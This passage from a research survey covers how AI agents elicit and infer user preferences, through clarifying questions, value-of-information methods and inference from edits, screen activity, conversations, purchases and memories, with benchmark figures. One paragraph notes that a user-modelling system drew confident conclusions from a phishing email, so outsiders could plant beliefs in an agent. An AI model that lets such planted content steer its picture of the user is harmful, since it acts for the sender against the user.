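Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on the missing information. They propose an upper limit on the value of an answer at time *t*:

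value at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the steps so far that depended on the missing information)

If 40 per cent of the steps so far rested on a guess about the traveller's priorities, an answer worth 2.8 at the start would now be worth at most 1.68. The formula treats all steps as equally important and assumes the agent cannot undo them, which fits flight booking poorly. Twenty searches based on a wrong guess do the traveller almost no harm, but the agent cannot undo even one non-refundable payment.

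The other benchmarks support this reservation. In software repair, agents that received the missing goal after 90 per cent of the work still had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never received it, presumably because code is easy to change. In the office tasks, when the agents received the goal made no clear difference, but they usually failed these tasks even with full instructions. The steep decline in the table comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. It is good evidence that late answers can be useless, but the 70 per cent mark may not apply to other work.

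The agent should find out early whether the traveller cares more about cost or time, because that determines which flights it looks for. It can wait until the payment page to ask for a frequent-flyer number. It can ask about the 14-hour layover only after the search has found it, and must do so before paying.

Gulati and colleagues also looked at when models choose to ask questions. They ran three models through 100 sessions each of office tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions came far too late to clarify a goal, but early enough to get a missing input.

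The models were told in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it, which makes Gemini's lack of questions more striking. Asking more often did not go with better results. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 per cent. The models differ in too many other ways to tell whether Claude's questions were better. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would ask today.

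## Choosing questions that reveal the most

An agent that decides to ask must still choose its questions. People will answer only a few, and they can answer some kinds much more accurately than others.

### The form of a question

| Form | Example | What the traveller has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Think of what is relevant and describe it |
| Rating | "From 1 to 5, how much would you mind a 14-hour layover?" | Put a feeling on a scale |
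| Comparison | "Which of these two tickets would you buy?" | Choose |
| Standard gamble | "Would you take the direct flight for certain, or a gamble between the cheap flight and missing the trip?" | Decide how much risk to accept |

Of the four, an open question is the most likely to reveal something the agent had not thought of, such as a traveller's bad back. But the answer rarely shows how much each thing matters. For example, a traveller who replies "comfort, but not at any price" has not said how much more they would pay for comfort.

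A rating is a number, but people use scales differently, so one traveller's 4 may mean the same as another's 2.

In a comparison, the user chooses between two options instead of describing their preferences. The traveller picks a ticket as they would on a booking site, and the agent works out the trade-off. The traveller doesn't have to understand, explain or quantify their preference. Each comparison reveals little, however, because an answer with two possibilities can at best halve the range of possible values. If the agent wants to know what a traveller would pay to avoid the layover, somewhere between $0 and $800, narrowing that to a range of $25 takes five comparisons, even if every answer is reliable.

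The *standard gamble* measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome by the risk they would take to get it. Suppose the cheap flight has a utility of 10 for a price-driven traveller and missing the trip has a utility of 0. The agent offers a choice between the direct flight for certain and a gamble between the cheap flight and missing the trip, and varies the odds until the traveller finds both options equally good. If that happens at a 60 per cent chance of the cheap flight, the direct flight has a utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent could obtain the 6 in the flight example this way.

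Medical researchers have used such questions for decades. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) quotes a typical one, about a pill that will either cure a condition or cause a painless death. The paper notes that people need training to answer and that many are still inconsistent. The results also depend on the order in which the interviewer varies the odds. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which the interviewer is trying to find.

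### Asking only what the decision needs

A full interview repeats this procedure for every possible outcome. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing, where combinations of the test, the baby's health, a possible miscarriage and later pregnancies gave more than 70 outcomes. Clinicians often avoided the interview by assuming that all patients had the same utilities, so they recommended testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how a woman weighed the risk of miscarriage against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

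Their method starts with a prior, which can come from earlier patients' utilities, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best decision given the current probabilities.
2. Estimate how much utility the person would lose, on average, if the questions stopped here. If the loss is small enough, recommend that decision.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the probabilities and start again.

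Each question offers a gamble at one set of odds, and the next question may be about a different outcome. The method doesn't need to find anyone's exact utilities.

Chajewska and colleagues also prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question sets the odds at a point where two decisions are equally good. Suppose an agent knows that a hotel near the station is worth 8 to a guest, and thinks a quieter hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Asking whether the quiet hotel is worth more than 5 would halve the range but wouldn't change the booking, because even after a "yes" the hotel's average value would be only 7.5. Asking whether it is worth more than 8 would get a "yes" only one time in five, but the guest would then gain 1 on average from the switch, so the question is worth 0.2.

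### Planning more than one question

Chajewska and colleagues' method values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole conversation as one decision problem instead. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequence of decisions by someone who cannot see the true state of things, here the person's utilities.) At each step the agent can make the final decision or pay the cost of another question. Apart from a discount on later steps, the value of its position is the larger of these two:

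- the expected utility of the best decision now
- for the best question, [sum over replies of P(reply) × value of the position after that reply] − cost of the question

The value after a reply can itself include further questions, so the agent plans ahead.

Boutilier's approach fixes a problem from the previous section. There, an agent that was 78 per cent sure the traveller was time-driven gained nothing from one answer that was 80 per cent reliable, although two such answers were worth 0.25 together. The agent would now plan to ask once and book the direct flight if the reply was "time". If the reply was "money", which would happen a third of the time, it would ask again in another way. This plan takes 1.33 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is less than about 0.19.

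Exact solutions can't be computed because there are infinitely many possible utilities. Boutilier approximates the values in advance so the agent can respond quickly during the conversation.

### When there is no prior

Both methods need a prior, and an agent may not have one it trusts. *Minimax regret* does not need one. The regret of a decision is how much worse it is than the best decision would have been. The agent finds each option's largest regret under any preferences it cannot rule out, then picks the option with the smallest. In the flight example, the cheap ticket's largest regret is 10, if the traveller cares most about time, and the direct flight's is 4, if the traveller cares most about price. The agent therefore books the direct flight, without using the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

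Worst-case regret can also guide which questions an agent asks. Wang and Boutilier compare several ways of reducing it with as few questions as possible. Suppose a direct flight costs $400 more and avoids a 14-hour layover, and the agent knows only that the traveller values an hour at between $0 and $60. Buying the cheaper ticket could leave the traveller with up to 14 × $60 − $400 = $440 of regret, while buying the direct one could leave them with up to $400. The agent would buy the direct ticket, but asking a question first could lower the worst-case regret.

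| Question | Worst-case regret after "yes" | Worst-case regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is an hour worth at least $10 to you? | $260 | $0 |
| Is an hour worth at least $30 to you? | $0 | $20 |
| Would you pay $400 to avoid this layover? | $0 | $0 |

A cautious agent judges each question by its worse reply, so it prefers the last one, which is also the easiest to answer.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each preference is, so an extreme possibility can determine the decision. If the agent had set the upper limit at $55 an hour instead of $60, the cheap ticket's worst case would have been $370, and the agent would have bought it. The limits therefore serve partly as a prior, though no one has to justify them as probabilities. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) suggests a compromise in which the agent uses whatever probabilities it has to choose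 its questions but still makes the final decision by minimax regret.

### Learning more or deciding better

Many systems choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Information gain is measured in bits. A reliable answer to a question with two possible answers provides one bit if both were equally likely, and less on average if one was more likely.

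Suppose the agent booking the flight must also choose a seat. The traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle, and the wrong seat would lower their utility by 0.2 points. Asking about the seat provides 1 bit of information and raises expected utility by 0.1. Asking whether money or time matters more provides only 0.88 bits, because the agent already considers money the more likely answer, but it raises expected utility by 2.8. An agent that maximises information gain would ask about the seat first.

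Information gain is still useful when an agent can't calculate how much an answer would improve later decisions. For example, an agent setting up a profile for a new user may not know what those decisions will be. But if it is helping with a particular purchase, it should ask the question whose answer would most improve that purchase.

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes a similar method for people renting a home. A language model first interviews the person about their limits and rough priorities. The system then shows pairs of homes, choosing the pair whose better home has the highest expected utility. For the traveller, the cheap and direct tickets make an ideal pair, because each type of traveller would find their favourite in it. Two terrible tickets might also reveal something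 about the traveller, but this method would avoid that pair because neither ticket would be worth buying.

In tests with simulated renters, starting with weights stated by the language model worked worse than starting with the same weights for everyone. Asking the model to rank the features instead, then drawing uncertain weights from that ranking, improved accuracy.

Roboticists have chosen comparisons in a similar way. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a method for learning a person's reward function by choosing which comparisons to show them. This is a more deliberate form of inverse reinforcement learning, since the system does not have to wait for the person to reveal a preference.

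### Letting a language model ask

The classical methods need someone to list the relevant features beforehand. A language model can both suggest features and hold the conversation. Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They tested three versions using GPT-4: one made up borderline cases for people to judge, one asked yes-or-no questions, and one asked open questions.

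The 388 participants answered questions or wrote instructions, except for some in the news task, who labelled real articles. Everyone then judged a set of test cases (16 articles, 28 situations in which someone might steal bread, or 54 email addresses), and the model predicted their judgements.

The main score rewarded learning quickly as well as accurately. On this score, open questions beat written instructions on two of the three tasks, and also beat labelled examples on articles. After the full five minutes, open questions were generally still ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin, so their clearest advantage was speed.

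People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing instructions, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. They also overestimated how complete their instructions were. On a seven-point scale, those who wrote about their taste in news rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

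GATE prompts the model to ask informative questions but does not calculate whether they are informative. In a test with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running, the model asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience. Current models are much better at conversation, but they can still ask sensible questions whose answers will not affect the decision.

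Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, address this with a system called OPEN, which divides the work between a language model and a statistical one:

1. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them.
2. The statistical model uses the ranking to set a prior over how much weight the person gives each feature.
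3. It finds the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Each option has two of the features.
4. The language model puts the comparison into words and adds sample articles.
5. The statistical model updates the weights, treating the answer as a noisily rational choice.
6. After several rounds, it predicts which real articles the person would prefer.

About 40 people tried each version of the system, and the complete version did best. Predictions were worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself, and also when people saw the bare features instead of a worded question. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. The best form of question therefore depends partly on what will process the answer, because a language model can use an explanation, while a formula for estimating weights needs choices.

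Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, as the stated rankings did in Lai and colleagues' email study. OPEN cannot learn a preference that depends on a combination of features, because it adds up separate weights for a fixed list of them.

Another approach is to train the model to ask better clarifying questions, rather than add a calculation. STaR-GATE, which Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues presented in 2024, does this by fine-tuning the questioner.

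### Using what other people want

An agent in a cold start can learn more from each answer if it knows which preferences tend to go together. Suppose 80 per cent of price-driven travellers would do without a checked bag, compared with 30 per cent of time-driven ones. The agent initially estimates a 65 per cent chance that a particular traveller would do without one. If it asks whether money or time matters more and the traveller says "money", its estimate rises to about 75 per cent, even though the question wasn't about luggage.

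*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska and Getoor, 2013) uses this idea by sorting known utility functions into clusters and asking a new person just enough questions to place them in a cluster. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, in a method called PEP. In its example, two people ask what to do about a headache. One is a runner with a race tomorrow who wants ibuprofen, and the other is pregnant and does not know to avoid it. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, but each person cares about two to four of them.

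PEP first uses other users' complete profiles to learn how preferences correlate. With a new user, it picks five questions one at a time, updates its estimates after each answer, and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. A language model then writes a reply to suit that profile.

PEP has about 10,000 parameters. The main baseline was a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning. Its only feedback was a score for the final reply, which made it hard to learn which questions had helped. On the maths problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions, whatever they answered. On the scale below, 0 is a reply that ignores the user and 100 is a reply based on their full profile.

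| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| PEP | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise that PEP scored 12 points higher than reinforcement learning. Assuming that everyone was average, without asking anything, also beat reinforcement learning on three of the four tasks, and PEP's five questions added about five points to that. Most of this improvement came from the correlations. Choosing the questions cleverly added little, since PEP needed only six random questions to do as well as it did with five chosen ones.

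### Answers that can be used again

An agent that works for the same person for months can reuse what it learns. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into written rules. CLIPR starts with examples of the requests it will face, without the right answers. It looks for ways the possible actions differ, asks about those the conversation hasn't settled, and writes rules such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last revision.

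In a study of 30 people, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 84.0 per cent of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5 per cent for GATE. In situations unlike the examples, the scores were 87.3 and 85.3 per cent, too close to show a real difference. Some of CLIPR's advantage may have come from feedback it received during the test, rather than from better questions or the rules. With a simulated user and a longer conversation, GATE scored 100 per cent on the familiar situations and CLIPR 94.6.

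One advantage of written rules is that people can read them. Nearly all participants (96.7 per cent) agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. This is encouraging, but choice blindness makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, choose questions for their value in later tasks. Suppose it costs 0.15 to ask which seat a traveller likes, and knowing this improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers one booking at a time will never ask, but over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20. The value of asking is:

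value = expected gain summed over later tasks − cost of asking − risk from disclosing the answer

To estimate the gain, the agent predicts how often each kind of task will come up and uses sample tasks to calculate how much the answer would improve its choices. Wang and colleagues tested this with 180 simulated users, each with ten tasks. Net utility in the table is the total utility across those tasks minus penalties for asking and disclosure.

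| How the agent chose questions | Questions asked | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Asked everything it could | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Asked what a language model thought most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Value for the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Value for later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Knew the answers and the future tasks | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Letting a language model judge what was worth knowing worked worse than asking nothing, because the model asked far too many questions. It had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have been more selective. Looking ahead to later tasks worked best among the realistic methods, but its lead over considering only the current task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

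The benefit came mainly from preferences that no single task justified asking about. Over 20 tasks, these made up 34.4 per cent of the missing preferences that were worth learning. The forward-looking agent learned 80.3 per cent of them, compared with 5.1 per cent for the agent that considered only the current task. Among users who had such preferences, looking ahead raised net utility by a significant 0.26. But an agent that knew the future did better still while learning only 44.9 per cent of them, so the forward-looking agent probably asked some unnecessary questions.

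### Stable preferences and truthful answers

| Method | What it assumes about preferences | What it assumes about answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive utility elicitation | Fixed during the interview | True |
| Boutilier's sequential method | Never change | Sometimes wrong, at a known rate |
| Minimax regret, as used above | Fixed | True |
| GATE | No explicit model of change | The language model decides how to interpret them |
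| OPEN | Fixed weights | Noisily rational choices |
| PEP | Fixed for the task | Tested only with simulated users who answered from their profile |
| CLIPR | Stable while the rules are in use | May mislead, but the user's verdict on each decision must be right |
| Choosing questions for later tasks | Last from one task to the next | True, or the user refuses |

An agent that assumes answers are true cannot recover from a false one. Suppose a price-driven traveller says "time" by mistake. If the agent treats this answer as certain, it reduces the probability that the traveller is price-driven to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the agent instead expects one answer in five to be wrong, the probability falls only to 0.37, and it returns to 0.70 when the agent finds last year's booking with the nine-hour stopover.

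Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with a simulated user whose answers deliberately contradicted their own preferences. CLIPR proposed 33 changes to its rules based on those answers and rejected 25 because they would have made earlier decisions worse. This check depends on the user correctly approving or correcting each decision, so it is weaker if the user approves a bad booking without reading it.

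None of these methods represents a preference that changes over time. An agent that relies on an old answer could keep buying the traveller long layovers and have no reason to ask again. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see, edit and delete what an agent has stored about them.

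## How language-model agents infer preferences from edits, conversations and records

Even a well-chosen question takes up the user's time. An agent built on a language model can instead learn from evidence that already exists, such as edited drafts, old conversations and past purchases. It can read this evidence directly, usually without the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning.

Language-model agents tend to store a preference as a sentence, such as "accepts long layovers to save money", though Xu and colleagues note that some systems use numerical rewards or embeddings (lists of numbers that a model can compare). The model reads the evidence and writes the sentence that, in its judgement, best explains it. This judgement replaces the likelihood, P(e | θ), and the system usually doesn't list alternative explanations or calculate a posterior.

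A sentence can describe a preference that nobody thought to put on a list of features, and the user can read and correct it, as with CLIPR's rules. But it can easily leave out how strong the evidence was. The traveller's nine-hour stopover, for example, was weaker evidence of thrift if the direct flight was full. An agent that writes down only "accepts long layovers to save money" loses that reason for doubt and will treat the sentence as fact when it makes the next booking.

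### Edits to drafts

A user who corrects an agent's draft shows the agent a version they like better, without doing any extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. It measures the user's effort by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens (words or parts of words) that turns the draft into the user's version. The agent tries to minimize the total over many drafts.

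Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged, because training a separate copy for each user would be expensive and might undo the model's safety testing. It works like this:

1. CIPHER finds the past tasks most similar to the new one, along with the preferences it inferred from them.
2. The model combines these preferences into one description.
3. The model writes a draft to suit that description.
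4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it used. Otherwise it asks the model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

The first step allows for people who want different things in different situations, such as chatty emails to friends and formal ones to their manager.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing both the agent and the user. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages, and the agent did not know each document's type. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the user's editing by up to 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. An agent that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86 and 94 per cent. When the agent used either of two methods that learned a single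 preference for all documents, the user edited the summaries more than when it learned nothing. An agent could make the same mistake by learning a single preference for a traveller who wants different things from business trips and holidays.

These tests made little use of real people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simplified versions of such methods on both real and simulated users. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the methods outperformed a non-learning agent after one edited summary but did not improve further. When 30 people each edited ten summaries for either children or busy managers, Gröner and Chiou concluded that the methods brought no benefit.

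The simulated users rewrote their summaries thoroughly and consistently, which made their preferences easy to infer. People often cut only a few sentences. Their texts for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. In one case the model correctly noted that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but recorded no lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

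The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, with 8 to 13 people in each of its three groups. It also used GPT-4o, now an old model, and simplified methods that left out CIPHER's search for similar tasks. But the human results point to a weakness in CIPHER's last step, which treats its description as confirmed whenever a person leaves a draft alone, even if they only thought the draft was good enough.

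People also make edits that have nothing to do with taste. A traveller who changes the date on a draft itinerary, for example, is probably correcting a mistake rather than revealing a lasting preference. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies medical documents, warns against treating every edit by a clinician as a correct example to learn from. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for planning and sending emails, the model learns from an edit to an email only if it first judges that the edit concerns format or style.

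### Activity on a computer

An agent that watches the screen has far more to learn from. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns whatever a person does on their computer into a list of statements about them. It has five steps:

1. *Observe.* The system takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a model describes what changed.
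2. *Audit.* A model judges whether the person would expect this information to be recorded, and blocks it if not. A banking password should stop here.
3. *Propose.* A model explains what the activity suggests, writes a statement, and gives it a confidence from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.
4. *Retrieve.* The system looks for related statements that it already holds, favouring recent ones.
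5. *Revise.* A model rewrites the old statements in light of the new ones and sets the confidence again.

In one example, the system has recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revises its statement to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Shaikh and colleagues describe this kind of learning as loosely Bayesian. It is loose here because Bayes' rule would not produce certainty from two such observations.

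Eighteen people fed their last 200 emails to the system, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 per cent as correct, including all of those to which the system had assigned a confidence of 10. Versions without retrieval and revision were about as accurate.

They did improve the confidence figures. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval, but giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18. In a later trial with screenshots, 79 per cent of the statements were correct and the score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. The system was not confident enough in true statements. Shaikh and colleagues prefer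 this to overconfidence, and they are probably right about an agent that can spend the user's money, but an underconfident agent will also ask unnecessary questions.

The evidence can mislead the system, which drew fairly confident conclusions about one participant's interests from a phishing email. Anyone who can message a user can therefore influence what the agent believes about that user, and a company selling business-class seats would have a reason to try. The privacy check was also imperfect, as participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as breaches, some of which named their friends.

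The screenshot trial tested an assistant called Gumbo, which used the statements to offer help. It applied Horvitz's rule for deciding when to interrupt, with a language model estimating the necessary probabilities, benefits and drawbacks. Too many suggestions still got through, because the rule applies to each one separately, regardless of how many others the user has just seen. The researchers therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute. Five people used it for five days, and on the first day it only watched. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of them wanted to keep it. For one participant who was moving house, Gumbo planned a schedule backwards from the moving date and found removal firms. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through someone else, and one said they would never have installed Gumbo otherwise.

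Two later systems extend this approach. *Deep Personalization* (2026) also gives its model a record of whether the user accepted, dismissed or ignored its recent suggestions. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict what a user would do next. A language model judged 17.1 per cent of the predictions to be well aligned with what the person did, which is respectable when thousands of actions are possible. Predicting actions is also a stricter test than asking people whether a statement about them is true, since many true statements are obvious.

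### Past conversations

Conversations contain more explicit preferences than screenshots do, but a useful remark may be months old and come from a conversation about something else. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiling to Synthesis*, give the example of someone who loves spicy food and has recently had a wisdom tooth out. When asked to order dinner, an agent typically orders something spicy, although it can recall the extraction if asked. An agent booking a flight might likewise miss that the user mentioned a bad back when asking for stretching exercises, because a search of old conversations for "flight" would not find the remark.

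Their system, IBA-Agent, goes through these steps before it acts:

1. It writes several searches of the history, covering the user's style, preferred formats, trade-offs such as cost against quality, past complaints and corrections, and habits.
2. It retrieves the passages closest in meaning to each search and removes duplicates.
3. A model scores each passage from 0 to 10 for how clearly it reveals a preference, and the agent keeps those that score at least 5.
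4. The model extracts the preferences that matter for the present task and turns them into a plan, such as a list of constraints on the order.
5. It writes the text or fills in the details of the booking or purchase.

Song and colleagues tested IBA-Agent on 6,962 tasks for invented people. GPT-5.1 generated their histories, in which only about one exchange in a hundred was relevant to the task. The score is the average percentage of a user's hidden requirements that the agent met. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9 with an ordinary search of the history, 78.8 with IBA-Agent, and 81.9 when it could call IBA-Agent's steps as tools. Claude Code and Hermes Agent, two general-purpose agents running on the same model, scored about 63. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scored 78.1 with IBA-Agent, compared with 69.2 for GPT-5.1 with the ordinary search. Newer models exist, but the comparison suggests that the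 procedure mattered more than model size.

Finding the evidence contributed most to IBA-Agent's score. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, removing its special retrieval lowered the score by 8.3 points, while removing the steps that extract preferences and fit them to the task lowered it by 2.5. All the models were better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them. In one case, a user had switched from three meals a day to four, but neither IBA-Agent nor the plain model adjusted the diet plan.

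Each synthetic history contained a preference that a language model had put there for another model to find. The three judges were also language models, and one was DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. Real conversations may contain no clue to the user's preferences, or several that conflict.

How a person expresses a preference also matters. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated conversations that expressed each preference in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several sessions. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse as the wording became less direct and the history longer. Multiple-choice questions overstated their ability, apparently because a model could often pick the correct option because it stood out, without knowing the user's preference.

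### Past purchases

Purchase records avoid the problem of invented users. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people watch videos and buy things. In each session, the shopper searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. The agent sees a search, some of the shopper's history and the products they viewed (about 14 on average), and has to pick the one they bought.

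The researchers used the first and last searches from each session. The first was usually vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the last was more specific, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table shows how often each model's first choice, based on the first search, was the product the shopper bought. Random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time.

| Model | No history | 6 past records | 60 past records |
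|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
| UniSAR (trained recommender) | 14.1% | not tested | 25.9% |

Giving the general models six past records raised their accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and giving them sixty raised it by at most 2. UniSAR, a recommender system trained on this platform's data, gained nearly 12 points from past records. It had learned from many shoppers which purchases predict which later ones, so it had something like an estimate of P(e | θ) based on data. The general models had to infer what an old purchase implied without such an estimate.

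UniSAR started so far behind that its larger gain only brought it level with GPT-5.2. When each system could name five products, GPT-5.2 included the right one 78 per cent of the time and UniSAR 59 per cent. History helped the general models less when the search was vague, which is when an agent most needs that history. When the search was specific, sixty records raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4 to 37.4 per cent.

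When Yang and colleagues had a model summarise the shopper's preferences first, two models improved only slightly and GPT-5.2 did not improve. They got better results by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the vague search using the shopper's past records in the same category. This raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 24.2 to 26.2 per cent, and the score of a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering from 24.2 to 26.9 per cent.

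These scores look low partly because the test is hard. When the alternatives were random products instead of ones the shopper had considered, GPT-5.2 was right 95.9 per cent of the time, but a benchmark with random alternatives mostly tests whether a model can match a search to a product. The highest possible score is also unclear, since the same shopper might have bought a different shirt the next day. Still, the results agree with those of Saracay and colleagues, whose models recommended worse products when they had the users' histories. Newer models may use such records better.

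### Memories that do not apply

An agent can also give too much weight to what it remembers, which matters more now that ordinary assistants have memories. During 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and Google and Anthropic added similar features to Gemini and Claude. That year Microsoft also released Recall, which saves regular snapshots of the screen on some Windows computers if the owner turns it on.

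Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that searches its memory for "music" will find the preference and may recommend fast tracks. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs requests with remembered preferences and asks a model to choose between three ways of using each one:

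- *Ignore* it, as with the rhythmic music.
- Let it *support* the answer, which then includes both suggestions based on the preference and general ones.
- Let it *dominate*, so that every suggestion fits the preference.

People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent, although they were prompted to consider whether the preference applied. The models did much better when the preference should dominate, with GPT-4.1 scoring 96 per cent and GPT-5 82 per cent. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73 per cent of cases, and no model did so in more than 6 per cent.

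Feng and colleagues tested four models, all now old, and concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Models tend to use irrelevant preferences because text in the prompt makes related words more likely in the answer.

The paper's remedy, RP-Reasoner, restores the two parts of Bayes' rule. For each way of using a preference, the model generates the request this user would have made if they had meant that. It compares this with the actual request, as a stand-in for the likelihood. It separately rates how plausible each intention is given its memory, as a stand-in for the prior. It then ranks the intentions by both measures and picks the one with the best combined rank.

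Suppose an agent remembers that a traveller accepts long layovers to save money, and the traveller now writes "I need to be in Washington by noon on Friday". Someone who still wanted to put saving money first would probably have mentioned the price. The wording better fits a trip where time matters, so the agent should give the old preference less weight.

RP-Reasoner correctly judged 83 per cent of the preferences in a set of failures from a commercial assistant, compared with 55 per cent for a plain prompt. Simply reminding the model to check whether its memories applied reduced the figure to 24 per cent.

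### Goals the user left out

A person's plan can also reveal what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, leaving them overdrawn.

They turned this kind of misunderstanding into 500 planning problems, with tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The agent knew only some of the person's goals and had to infer the rest from the steps the person expected it to take. Those expectations were based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. For example, a plan that includes calibrating a camera suggests that the person wants a photograph.

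Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B found 30 to 75 per cent of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. They identified the exact set of goals in 8 to 56 per cent of problems. None of the four models in this test asked the person anything, but the prompt asked them to name the goals and did not suggest that they could ask questions.

In a second test, the models were prompted to ask questions, and another language model answered as the person. Gemma then found 66 per cent of the hidden goals in the block problems, up from 33 per cent, and also improved on the other four types. Qwen improved slightly on the block problems and did a little worse on the rest. The answers sometimes contained errors and sometimes listed the goals outright, so the test is weak evidence of how much a real user's answers would help. The models are also fairly small, and larger ones may infer more.

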